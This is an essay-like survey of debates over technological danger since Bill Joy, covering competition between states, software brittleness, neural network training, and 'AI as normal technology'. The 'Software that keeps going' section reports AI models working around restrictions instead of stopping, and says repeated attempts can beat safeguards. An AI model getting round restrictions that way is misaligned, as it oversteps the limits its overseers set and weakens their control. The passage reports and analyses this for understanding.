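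That is why his criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom looks weaker now. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists, who ask for equal treatment because evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof. Uncertainty does not make two outcomes equally likely, but Bostrom's conclusion only required the chance of intelligent machines to be large enough to matter. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

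### How much attention a remote danger deserves

Defenders of speculation argued that being unprepared would be worse than worrying about something that never happens. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), the philosopher Diane Michelfelder added that speculation can bring out values and raise questions that people would otherwise overlook, and offer new ways to frame an issue. She drew partly on the history of environmental ethics.

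In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip answered the argument about preparedness. In 2003 three scholars in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. By 2009 there were more than 100 papers and reports and a dedicated journal, but Nordmann and Rip thought too much of this work dealt with speculative thought-reading devices. That took time away from studying deep-brain stimulation, which helps people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter mood and even personality. They wanted scholars to check the quality of technological promises before discussing what would follow from them.

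Both sides are partly right, because the value of thinking about a danger depends on how much the work would reduce it, as well as on its size and likelihood. Suppose a remote technology has a 1 percent chance of doing 10,000 units of harm, and a present one is certain to do 50. The remote technology has the larger expected harm, 100 units against 50. Suppose also that a year of work now would reduce the present harm by 10 percent but the remote harm by only 0.1 percent, because nobody knows what the machine will look like. The year would then prevent 5 units of expected harm if spent on the present technology and 0.1 if spent on the remote one.

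The answer reverses if early action is much more effective than late action. Joy believed this about self-replicating technologies, since knowledge is hard to take back once people have it. Nordmann and Rip's appeal to limited resources does not refute him, because he could accept that resources are limited and still say they would do the most good if devoted to GNR.

### Competition without a law of progress

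Scholars of technology had long used "technological determinism" mainly as a term of criticism. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to work out what was true in the idea. He treated it as a family of claims, some strong and some weak, that give more weight than usual to technology's independence or to its effects on society.

Some forms of technological determinism are fairly mild. Thomas Hughes, the historian who studied Edison's light bulb, later wrote of "technological momentum." In his account, people can shape a young system quite easily, but an old one shapes them more, because they have invested so much money in it and built so many careers and habits around it.

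The people in the dispute over Joy's essay can be placed by what they thought was open to choice:

| | The path of technology | What happens once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Open, if people act together soon | Mostly fixed |
| Kurzweil | General direction fixed, details open | Open |
| Brown and Duguid | Open | Open |
| Dafoe | Open locally, constrained in the long run | Constrained where it affects a society's power |

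Dafoe argued that scholars who find choice everywhere in the history of technology and those who find a fixed direction can both be right, mainly because they work at different scales. A historian studying one company's archives will find arguments, accidents and designs that nearly won, while someone comparing societies over a thousand years will see most of them end up with writing, guns and engines.

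Dafoe proposed a mechanism similar to natural selection, which he called military–economic adaptationism, to explain the long-run direction. Societies adopt different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways, and some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war. Its rivals then copy it, fall under its influence or lose territory to it. After enough rounds, most surviving societies use the powerful technologies, even if few people in any of them wanted that result.

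This is a special case of a broader theory, in which some process selects among combinations of technology and social organisation. The tastes and values of consumers or politicians can decide the outcome when they do the selecting, but power matters most when selection happens through war and trade.

### Two rival states

Suppose two states have economies of equal size. One adopts a technology that raises its annual growth from 2 to 3 percent, and the other refuses it on principle. After ten years the adopter's economy is only about 10 percent larger, and refusing still looks sustainable. After 100 years it is 2.7 times as large (1.03¹⁰⁰ / 1.02¹⁰⁰), and the adopter can pay for a much bigger army. The other state was free to refuse, and its choice made a real difference to how its people lived for generations. But unless something protects it, it will probably have to adopt the technology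 eventually or submit to a neighbour that did.

Adding more states makes restraint harder to maintain. If each of 20 states independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is only 12 percent (0.9²⁰). At least one state will probably not refuse, though nobody can say which will be first.

Japan went through something like this. Its armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns had united the country, they restricted gunmaking and mostly closed the country to foreigners. For more than 200 years Japan did little to improve its firearms, though historians disagree about how far it gave them up. It could safely neglect them because it had no serious rival at home or nearby. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate fell 15 years later, and the new government brought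 in modern weapons, conscription and national schooling. By 1895 Japan had defeated China. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe returned to how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

The mechanism also explains some evidence that scholars had used against determinism. MacKenzie and Wajcman's cases of I. G. Farben's gasoline from coal and the early microchip are good examples of social forces shaping technology, but in both cases the force was military rivalry. Dafoe could accept both accounts and add that rivalry pushes many societies in the same direction.

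### When competition leaves room for choice

Competition constrains only the choices that affect power. A keyboard layout doesn't affect a country's military strength, so chance could favour QWERTY. A rich country can also do without nuclear power stations if it can buy other fuel, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Europe restricted genetically modified crops but imported them as feed. The restraints that Brown and Duguid emphasised worked on technologies that a country could refuse without serious harm. We can therefore learn little from their examples about a technology that decides who wins wars or dominates the world economy, which is how governments and AI companies now tend to describe AI.

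A state can sometimes refuse a weapon that its rival has. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, which Joy called a "shining example" of relinquishment. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States did not suffer the disadvantage that a simple reading of the mechanism implies, because it had nuclear weapons and gained little from germs that were hard to aim. Joy's best precedent is therefore a case where the state gave up little. It also shows that a treaty without inspections can fail badly.

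States can escape the pressure in other ways. Some live safely under an ally's protection, as Japan and Germany have done without nuclear weapons of their own. Rivals can agree to refrain if each can check on the other. One dominant power, or a world government, could choose to go slowly without fear of being overtaken, though More was right that its subjects might face other dangers.

Danger can stop a race if it is large enough and both sides recognise it. Suppose a state gains 10 from having a technology its rival lacks, and loses 10 from lacking one its rival has. Suppose also that each state that adopts the technology adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 500. Adopting then adds 5 to a state's expected losses but improves its position by 10, whatever the rival does. So both adopt, their advantages cancel out, and each is 10 worse off than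 if neither had. If each adoption instead added 3 percentage points, the added expected loss would be 15, and both would refrain out of self-interest alone.

A moderately dangerous technology may therefore be harder to stop than a terrible one. The states also have to agree about the danger. If one believes the figure is 3 points and the other believes it is 1, the second will go ahead. Joy's attempt to persuade people of the danger makes more sense than his critics allowed, because a shared belief in the danger could change competitors' incentives. If people came to share Gilder and Vigilante's view that there was no danger, they would race to develop the technology.

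Selection also works only on societies that survive their mistakes. It can explain why people keep acquiring more powerful tools, but it doesn't ensure that they will learn to handle them safely. If a technology destroyed every society the first time it went wrong, there would be no surviving rival to copy.

Even where competition makes a technology very hard to avoid, people may be able to influence when it arrives and what comes before it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Dafoe and three colleagues, 2022) argues for this and recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. A government that cannot stop biologists everywhere from learning to build viruses could still pay for better vaccines and disease monitoring, and try to have both ready first.

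## Brittleness after software began to learn

Rivalry can push people to build an intelligent machine only if somebody can write the software. Lanier doubted that anybody could. In 2005 Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that robots can do only what people program them to do. In 2011 Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that nobody could write the software for a superhuman machine without first understanding the human mind. The two later arguments depended on the assumption that people must write, or at least understand, whatever makes a program intelligent. That assumption failed once engineers could train capable programs on examples.

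### The robot and the globe

Bringsjord answered Joy in "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", a paper for a 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, an American association of AI researchers. He agreed that the future might be dark, but thought Joy's reasoning about robots gave no reason to believe it. He thought people should worry about what some of us might do with robots rather than about the robots themselves.

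Bringsjord's example was PERI, a robot in his laboratory that held a small globe. As Sullins explains in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, dropping the globe represented doing something bad, and holding it represented doing something good. People had written the program that determined which PERI did. A random element could make PERI surprise its programmers, but chance would then determine what it did. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, describes a second experiment in which PERI followed an automatic theorem prover that worked out which actions were advisable. People had built the prover too, and Bringsjord concluded that robots would always remain under human control.

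Sullins objected that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so the argument would show that people aren't moral agents either. Simon replied that nobody designs a child gene by gene, whereas a programmer determines everything a robot can do. The dispute affects whom to blame, but a badly written program can cause a global disaster as easily as a wicked robot can. Programmers also can't always control the programs they write. Robert Morris's worm, for example, spread much faster than he had planned.

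In CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, Bringsjord called autonomy in future robots "a recipe for disaster" and worried about machines doing evil on their own as well as at someone's command. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed a remedy in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. People would choose an ethical code and translate it into formal logic, along with facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot could then take an action only with a proof that the code permitted it. The three researchers preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still misbehave later.

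Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose paper the organisers had rejected, thought the symposium had neglected learning. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that only one of the papers on how to build ethical machines used neural networks. He warned that an intelligent machine would learn its own model of the world from experience, and that this model could override ethical rules written in logic. His objection applies to current software better than the example of PERI does, because the most capable programs now learn most of what they can do.

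Bringsjord also suggested that 50 years of failure was enough to refute the idea that minds are a kind of computation, though he said his case against Joy didn't depend on this. Researchers had been trying since about 1950 and still had no machine that could converse like a sharp toddler. Less than 20 years later they had one, so 50 years was too short a limit for that test.

### The complexity brake

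In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves responded to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass human abilities by about 2045. They argued that this would require new software as well as faster hardware, and that the software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain, a problem they called the complexity brake.

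In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes a passage that contrasts the brain with a computer's memory, which contains billions of identical transistors. According to the passage, evolution and experience have shaped each brain circuit individually, so understanding one does not explain the rest. Kling thought complexity had also slowed progress on cancer and in macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that the world had seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

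Others thought people could copy a brain without understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already objected that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). The fruit fly's wiring map has so far supported Allen and Greaves's view.

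A third route was to build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps and finds that he gave little evidence for the step that rules out this route. He said AI research was far from success and not speeding up, but he offered no measure of its progress. According to Honan, Allen called AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle" and compared engineering a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

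In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book he was criticising. He also called Allen's objections "scientist's pessimism", much as he had accused Lanier of engineer's pessimism ten years earlier. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he returned to his stronger argument, that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation, but engineers can't work out from it what software to write.

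Engineers ended up taking the third route, without a deep understanding of cognition. AlphaGo was an early success, and language models went much further. The complexity brake still applies to understanding these systems, since researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large network. It has slowed the building of them much less. Allen and Greaves had expected ignorance to keep people from making powerful programs, and instead people made powerful programs that they don't understand. (Their forecast that the singularity will not arrive by 2045 could still prove correct.)

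Lanier had noticed the beginning of this. In his essay for Edge, he complained that many AI researchers had stopped caring how their programs worked and now treated the field as a craft. He admitted that a craft can produce plenty of useful technology.

### Why small errors rarely stop a network

In a hand-written program, a person has spelled out every step, and later steps usually rely on the exact results of earlier ones. The programmer of a neural network writes a more general formula with a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function f:

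output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Training sets the weights. The computer tries the network on an example, measures the error E, and calculates how E would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that controls the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network does well on the examples and, if the training worked, on new ones. Nobody chooses the final weights, so there is no longer a programmer who determines everything the robot can do, as there was in Simon's argument.

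The hand-written part can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT has a core of about 600 lines, though it relies on a large library of existing code. It can train a network with 124 million weights, equivalent to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Kurzweil had already argued that an error in one of many numbers matters little. Small errors in all of them are usually harmless too. Suppose a neuron adds 10,000 terms of about 1 each, and every term is wrong by 0.01, some too high and some too low at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of 0.01 × √10,000, or 1, which is 0.01 percent of the sum. Engineers use this to store weights with much less precision, often allowing each one only 16 possible values. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed that they could delete half of a language model's 175 billion weights with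 little loss of accuracy.

There are exceptions. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that deleting a single weight, out of about 7 billion, could leave a language model unable to produce sensible text. A one-bit memory error can also be large. In a common number format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would outweigh everything else in the sum.

Lanier wrote that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics." That complaint largely doesn't apply to a trained network, which is statistical. But "brittle" can mean several things. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh define brittle behaviour in *Brittle System Analysis* as a sudden, steep fall in performance, for example when an input goes beyond a specified limit. Lanier used the word more broadly, and his argument contains three separate claims: software crashes on small faults,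 is costly to change, and fails on inputs its makers did not expect.

### Crashes

Lanier is still right about crashes in hand-written software, including the software around trained networks. On 18 November 2025 a large part of the web stopped working because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of sites. Cloudflare detected bots with a trained model that used a file listing its input features. A database change filled the file with duplicate entries, and the hand-written program that loaded it crashed because it could not handle more than 200. The model itself could probably have tolerated considerable noise in its weights.

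A year later, between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were related. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

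The Associated Press did find an indirect link. AI had discovered many security flaws in existing software, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Rushed fixes can introduce new faults, and the US director of national intelligence blamed a rushed fix for the agency's outage. This is evidence that AI is making people change old code faster and that old code still breaks when they do, but not that trained networks crash.

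Many failures have more mundane causes. The blog post *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026) lists expired certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity, as a fault that repeatedly catches the industry unprepared. Each certificate includes its expiry date, so the problem is foreseeable.

### Changing old code

Lanier's second claim has weakened more. In September 2026 two people used AI agents to break a factoring record that had stood since 2020. Factoring here means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a much larger number. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as this is too hard to do.

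*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes how the factoring record rose from 829 to 896 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines.

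The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best public method is proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Web browsers phased out these keys more than a decade ago, but they may still be used in older equipment, the kind of legacy technology Lanier complained about.

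The agents' work was far more modest than the rewriting of Linux that some of Lanier's colleagues had imagined, since people set the goal and the mathematical method already existed. Still, adapting a large program to a different kind of processor is difficult, and Lanier had treated such work as a lasting obstacle.

Factoring is also an unusually favourable case. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, so a mistake in the new code cannot go unnoticed for long. The agents could also work on a copy, where their changes would not break anyone else's program. A bank replacing its payment system has neither advantage.

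Evidence from everyday programming is more mixed. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI, studied 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reported how often its agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent unaided in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely with the type of work: it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

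OpenAI was measuring its own products on its own tasks, so the rates may be different elsewhere. Code that serves models has to fit into a large system that other people depend on, which could explain the low figure, and Lanier would have expected a low figure for such code. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so it doesn't show that the obstacle is permanent. Changing software is still expensive in many places, partly because people have to review the results, but the cost now depends heavily on the task.

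### Unexpected inputs

The third kind of brittleness has changed the most. A hand-written program often stops with an error message when it gets an input its programmer forgot to handle. A neural network will calculate an output for any input of the right size, including nonsense, so the user may get no sign that anything has gone wrong.

A network is protected from random errors because they mostly cancel out, but an attacker who can choose the direction of every error can prevent this. The 10,000 random errors of 0.01 in the earlier example added up to only about 1, but they would add up to 100 if they all pointed the same way. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 percent confidence, by making changes too small for a person to see.

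Language models have similar weaknesses. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding an irrelevant remark to a mathematics problem, such as that cats sleep most of their lives, could more than double a model's chance of getting it wrong.

Later models do much better, but not perfectly. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed a test to find the mistakes that remain (*Humanity's First Exam*, November 2026). They started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and built 544 that people find easy. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try.

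Kelly and colleagues then used a stricter standard, which required a model to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. The average for the five best models fell to 86 percent. The score would hardly have fallen if the models had always missed a few questions and always got the rest right, so they must have been getting many questions right sometimes and wrong at other times. For comparison, a 97 percent chance of success on each attempt gives about an 86 percent chance of five successes in a row (0.97⁵).

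Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text questions. That makes sense if the model has misread the picture, since more reasoning won't correct the misreading.

Because the researchers built the test from known failures, its error rates should be higher than those in ordinary use. But the questions were easy for people, and errors on easy questions are a problem for anyone supervising a machine. We tend to assume that someone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, so we check the easy ones less.

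Bringsjord and colleagues had identified a further limit of testing. If a system passes 3,000 tests in a row, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only if future inputs resemble the tests, which unexpected inputs by definition do not. Their alternative, a proof for every action, is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can define in formal logic what counts as a good answer to every possible request.

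### Software that keeps going

Lanier's "insurance" against dangerous machines works only if faulty software stops. Engineers who design security systems must choose what those systems do when they fail. As *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* explains, a system that checks who may enter can be designed to "fail closed", shutting everyone out when it breaks down, or to "fail open", letting everyone in. The robots in Lanier's joke about a Windows crash fail closed. Agents built on language models often find another way to continue when something fails, which is a large part of their usefulness.

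If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it will succeed 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Repairing mistakes therefore overcomes most of the brittleness that Lanier relied on, even if the agent is no more accurate at each step.

An agent that is good at getting past accidental obstacles may also get past deliberate ones. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had mostly worked around restrictions where they could have stopped. A hand-written program normally just fails when it lacks permission to do something. Such failures had protected people without anyone planning for them, and designers now have to provide that protection deliberately.

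Unreliability still offers some protection against a long and secret plan, because one visible mistake could expose it. It offers much less against attempts that are easy to repeat. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody intervenes after the early failures, so protection depends as much on people noticing the failures as on the failures themselves.

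Lanier's argument about biological weapons has weakened for a similar reason. AI agents can now move data between biologists' isolated programs by reading one program's output and writing code to feed it into another. Making a weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked despite its money, but awkward software is a smaller part of the difficulty than it was in 2000.

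### Lanier on language models

In "There Is No A.I.", an essay for *The New Yorker* in April 2023, Lanier argued that people should think of the new AI systems as tools rather than creatures. He described language models as "an innovative form of social collaboration", because they combine the work of the many people who wrote their training data. He had been making the same point about computers since 2000, when he called AI a belief system instead of a technology.

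Lanier's view of brittleness had changed more. By then a scientist at Microsoft, he wrote that digital technology had always had a "brittle quality" that forced people to conform to it. He had wanted to cure this for decades, and he hoped the flexibility of the new systems would do so. For example, a website might rearrange itself for someone who is colour-blind.

In the same essay he accepted that people could design and operate the technology badly enough to cause human extinction. He thought treating it as a mythical being would make such mistakes more likely. Accepting that risk is hard to reconcile with his conclusion in 2000 that people would stay in control under every likely scenario, but it fits his older claim that people are responsible for what their machines do.

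His main proposal was "data dignity", a system for tracing what a model produces back to the people whose work most influenced it, so they could be credited and perhaps paid. He thought this would also make models safer, because people could see where a bad result came from. The difficulty is technical as well as political. Training spreads each document's influence over billions of weights, and the overlap that makes a network tolerant of small errors also makes it hard to tell which document led to a particular sentence.

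Lanier has continued to worry about what computers do to the people who use them. He told *The Guardian* in March 2023 that he was less afraid of an alien intelligence taking over than of people using technology to drive themselves insane. He wrote about people who fall in love with chatbots, and the power this could give the companies that run them, in a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You". That danger doesn't require reliable software, since people were already confiding in ELIZA in the 1960s.

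## How far institutions have slowed AI

Faulty software protects people less than Lanier expected in 2000, so protection now depends more on the institutions that Brown and Duguid trusted. The fullest recent argument like theirs is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually and in ways that people could influence.

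Like Brown and Duguid, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected technological determinism and traced both hopeful and fearful forecasts to a single mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor described this mistake as treating AI as if it were a separate species. Brown and Duguid's idea of co-evolution allowed for almost any outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's large economic and social effects would take decades. To explain why, they divided the path from a discovery to its effects into stages and looked for a limit on speed at each one.

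### From invention to diffusion

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is limited |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Products have to improve through real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
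| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Self-driving cars show how the risk of harm can limit the speed of innovation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop has taken more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses two sources of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system learns.

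An example from medicine shows why cautious organisations wait before adopting AI. The medical records company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

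In discussing how technologies spread, Narayanan and Kapoor drew on the economist Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

The limit on invention has the weakest support. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, which shows that a field can overlook a good idea but is little evidence of how fast it moves once it has found one. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, but this depends heavily on their view that the benefits and risks of AI came mainly from its deployment.

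### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor considered "superintelligence" incoherent as usually defined and preferred to ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always gained power by using tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people using AI. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. GPT-4's success in online debates does not test the prediction about persuasion, because the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

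Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to keep becoming more capable, perhaps indefinitely, but thought people could stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. To do this, engineers can already audit a system before its release, monitor it in use, install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and give it access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

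Narayanan and Kapoor thought the market would help too, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo took the lead, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But three companies are a small sample, and car crashes are unusually visible and hurt the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that regulators have to step in where companies can pass the cost of accidents on to others. They excluded military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission if Dafoe is right that societies have the least choice about technology when they compete for power.

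Their main policy goal was resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They wanted governments to fund defences, set up early warning systems, require reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. Although they are the most prominent recent defenders of the view that society slows technology, they opposed some of the strongest proposals for slowing AI. They rejected "nonproliferation", which means restricting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on publishing models. They argued that the knowledge is already widespread and that a society relying on such restrictions would be unprepared if a single model leaked. Like Brown and Duguid in 2001, they feared that alarm would lead to harmful remedies.

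In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers, and asked whether AI was normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Brown and Duguid's argument also failed to account for such attackers.

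Kapoor and Narayanan relied on defenders instead. Programs that find security flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair software. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. But Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that governments had invested little in resilience, and blamed slow procedures and too many veto points in Washington, which can delay defences against a technology as well as the technology itself.

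### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that the two had studied the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one survey said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a hospital has to buy a sepsis program, connect it to its records and train its staff.

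The group also questioned the limit on innovation. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving does not inherently require two decades of practice. Self-driving cars took that long because they needed far more data than a person does, and future systems may need less.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion." It matters how much people use a system and what they use it for. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, and neither measured how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

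The guide also contains some evidence for the sociotechnical view, though from only one forecaster. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor called its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", while Kokotajlo conceded that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Brown and Duguid would have expected someone who looked mainly at the technology to misjudge society, but they had also doubted that such a person could forecast the technology itself.

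The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that, in its scenario, AI becomes dangerous mainly through adoption by governments, armies and the AI companies themselves. A company can use its own model for research without selling it, waiting for a regulator or persuading a hospital to adopt it. The group expected this to lead within two to ten years to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

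Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a slow start does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is fair, since a technology that spreads like electricity might look much the same in its first few years as one that doesn't.

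### A company that tried to double its output

Programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work, so they provide some of the best evidence on how using AI affects output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer within 12 months. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so conditions were close to the best case for AI to increase output.

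The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers had started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each one's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of trends that affected everyone. But developers chose when to start, and may have done so when they were about to become more productive anyway.

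Output per developer nearly doubled, but only by the tenth month. It hardly changed when the target was announced, rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI, and kept rising with experience. Under the strictest controls, the gain attributable to AI was about 50 percent. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was largest in projects started since 2022 and very small in older code, which suggests that the legacy problem Lanier described still slows programmers.

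These extra changes doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously fall, though some design faults take years to appear.

Code review is a small example of a social brake, a professional habit that makes one person's work wait for another's judgement. It limited the company's output for a while, but a brake that costs money gives people a reason to automate it. Within months, the company had handed much of the reviewing to machines.

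### More code than finished software

Pull requests are also an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

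Commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 percent once developers added interactive agents, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. The number of new applications rose moderately across four large software marketplaces, but total use of new applications did not rise.

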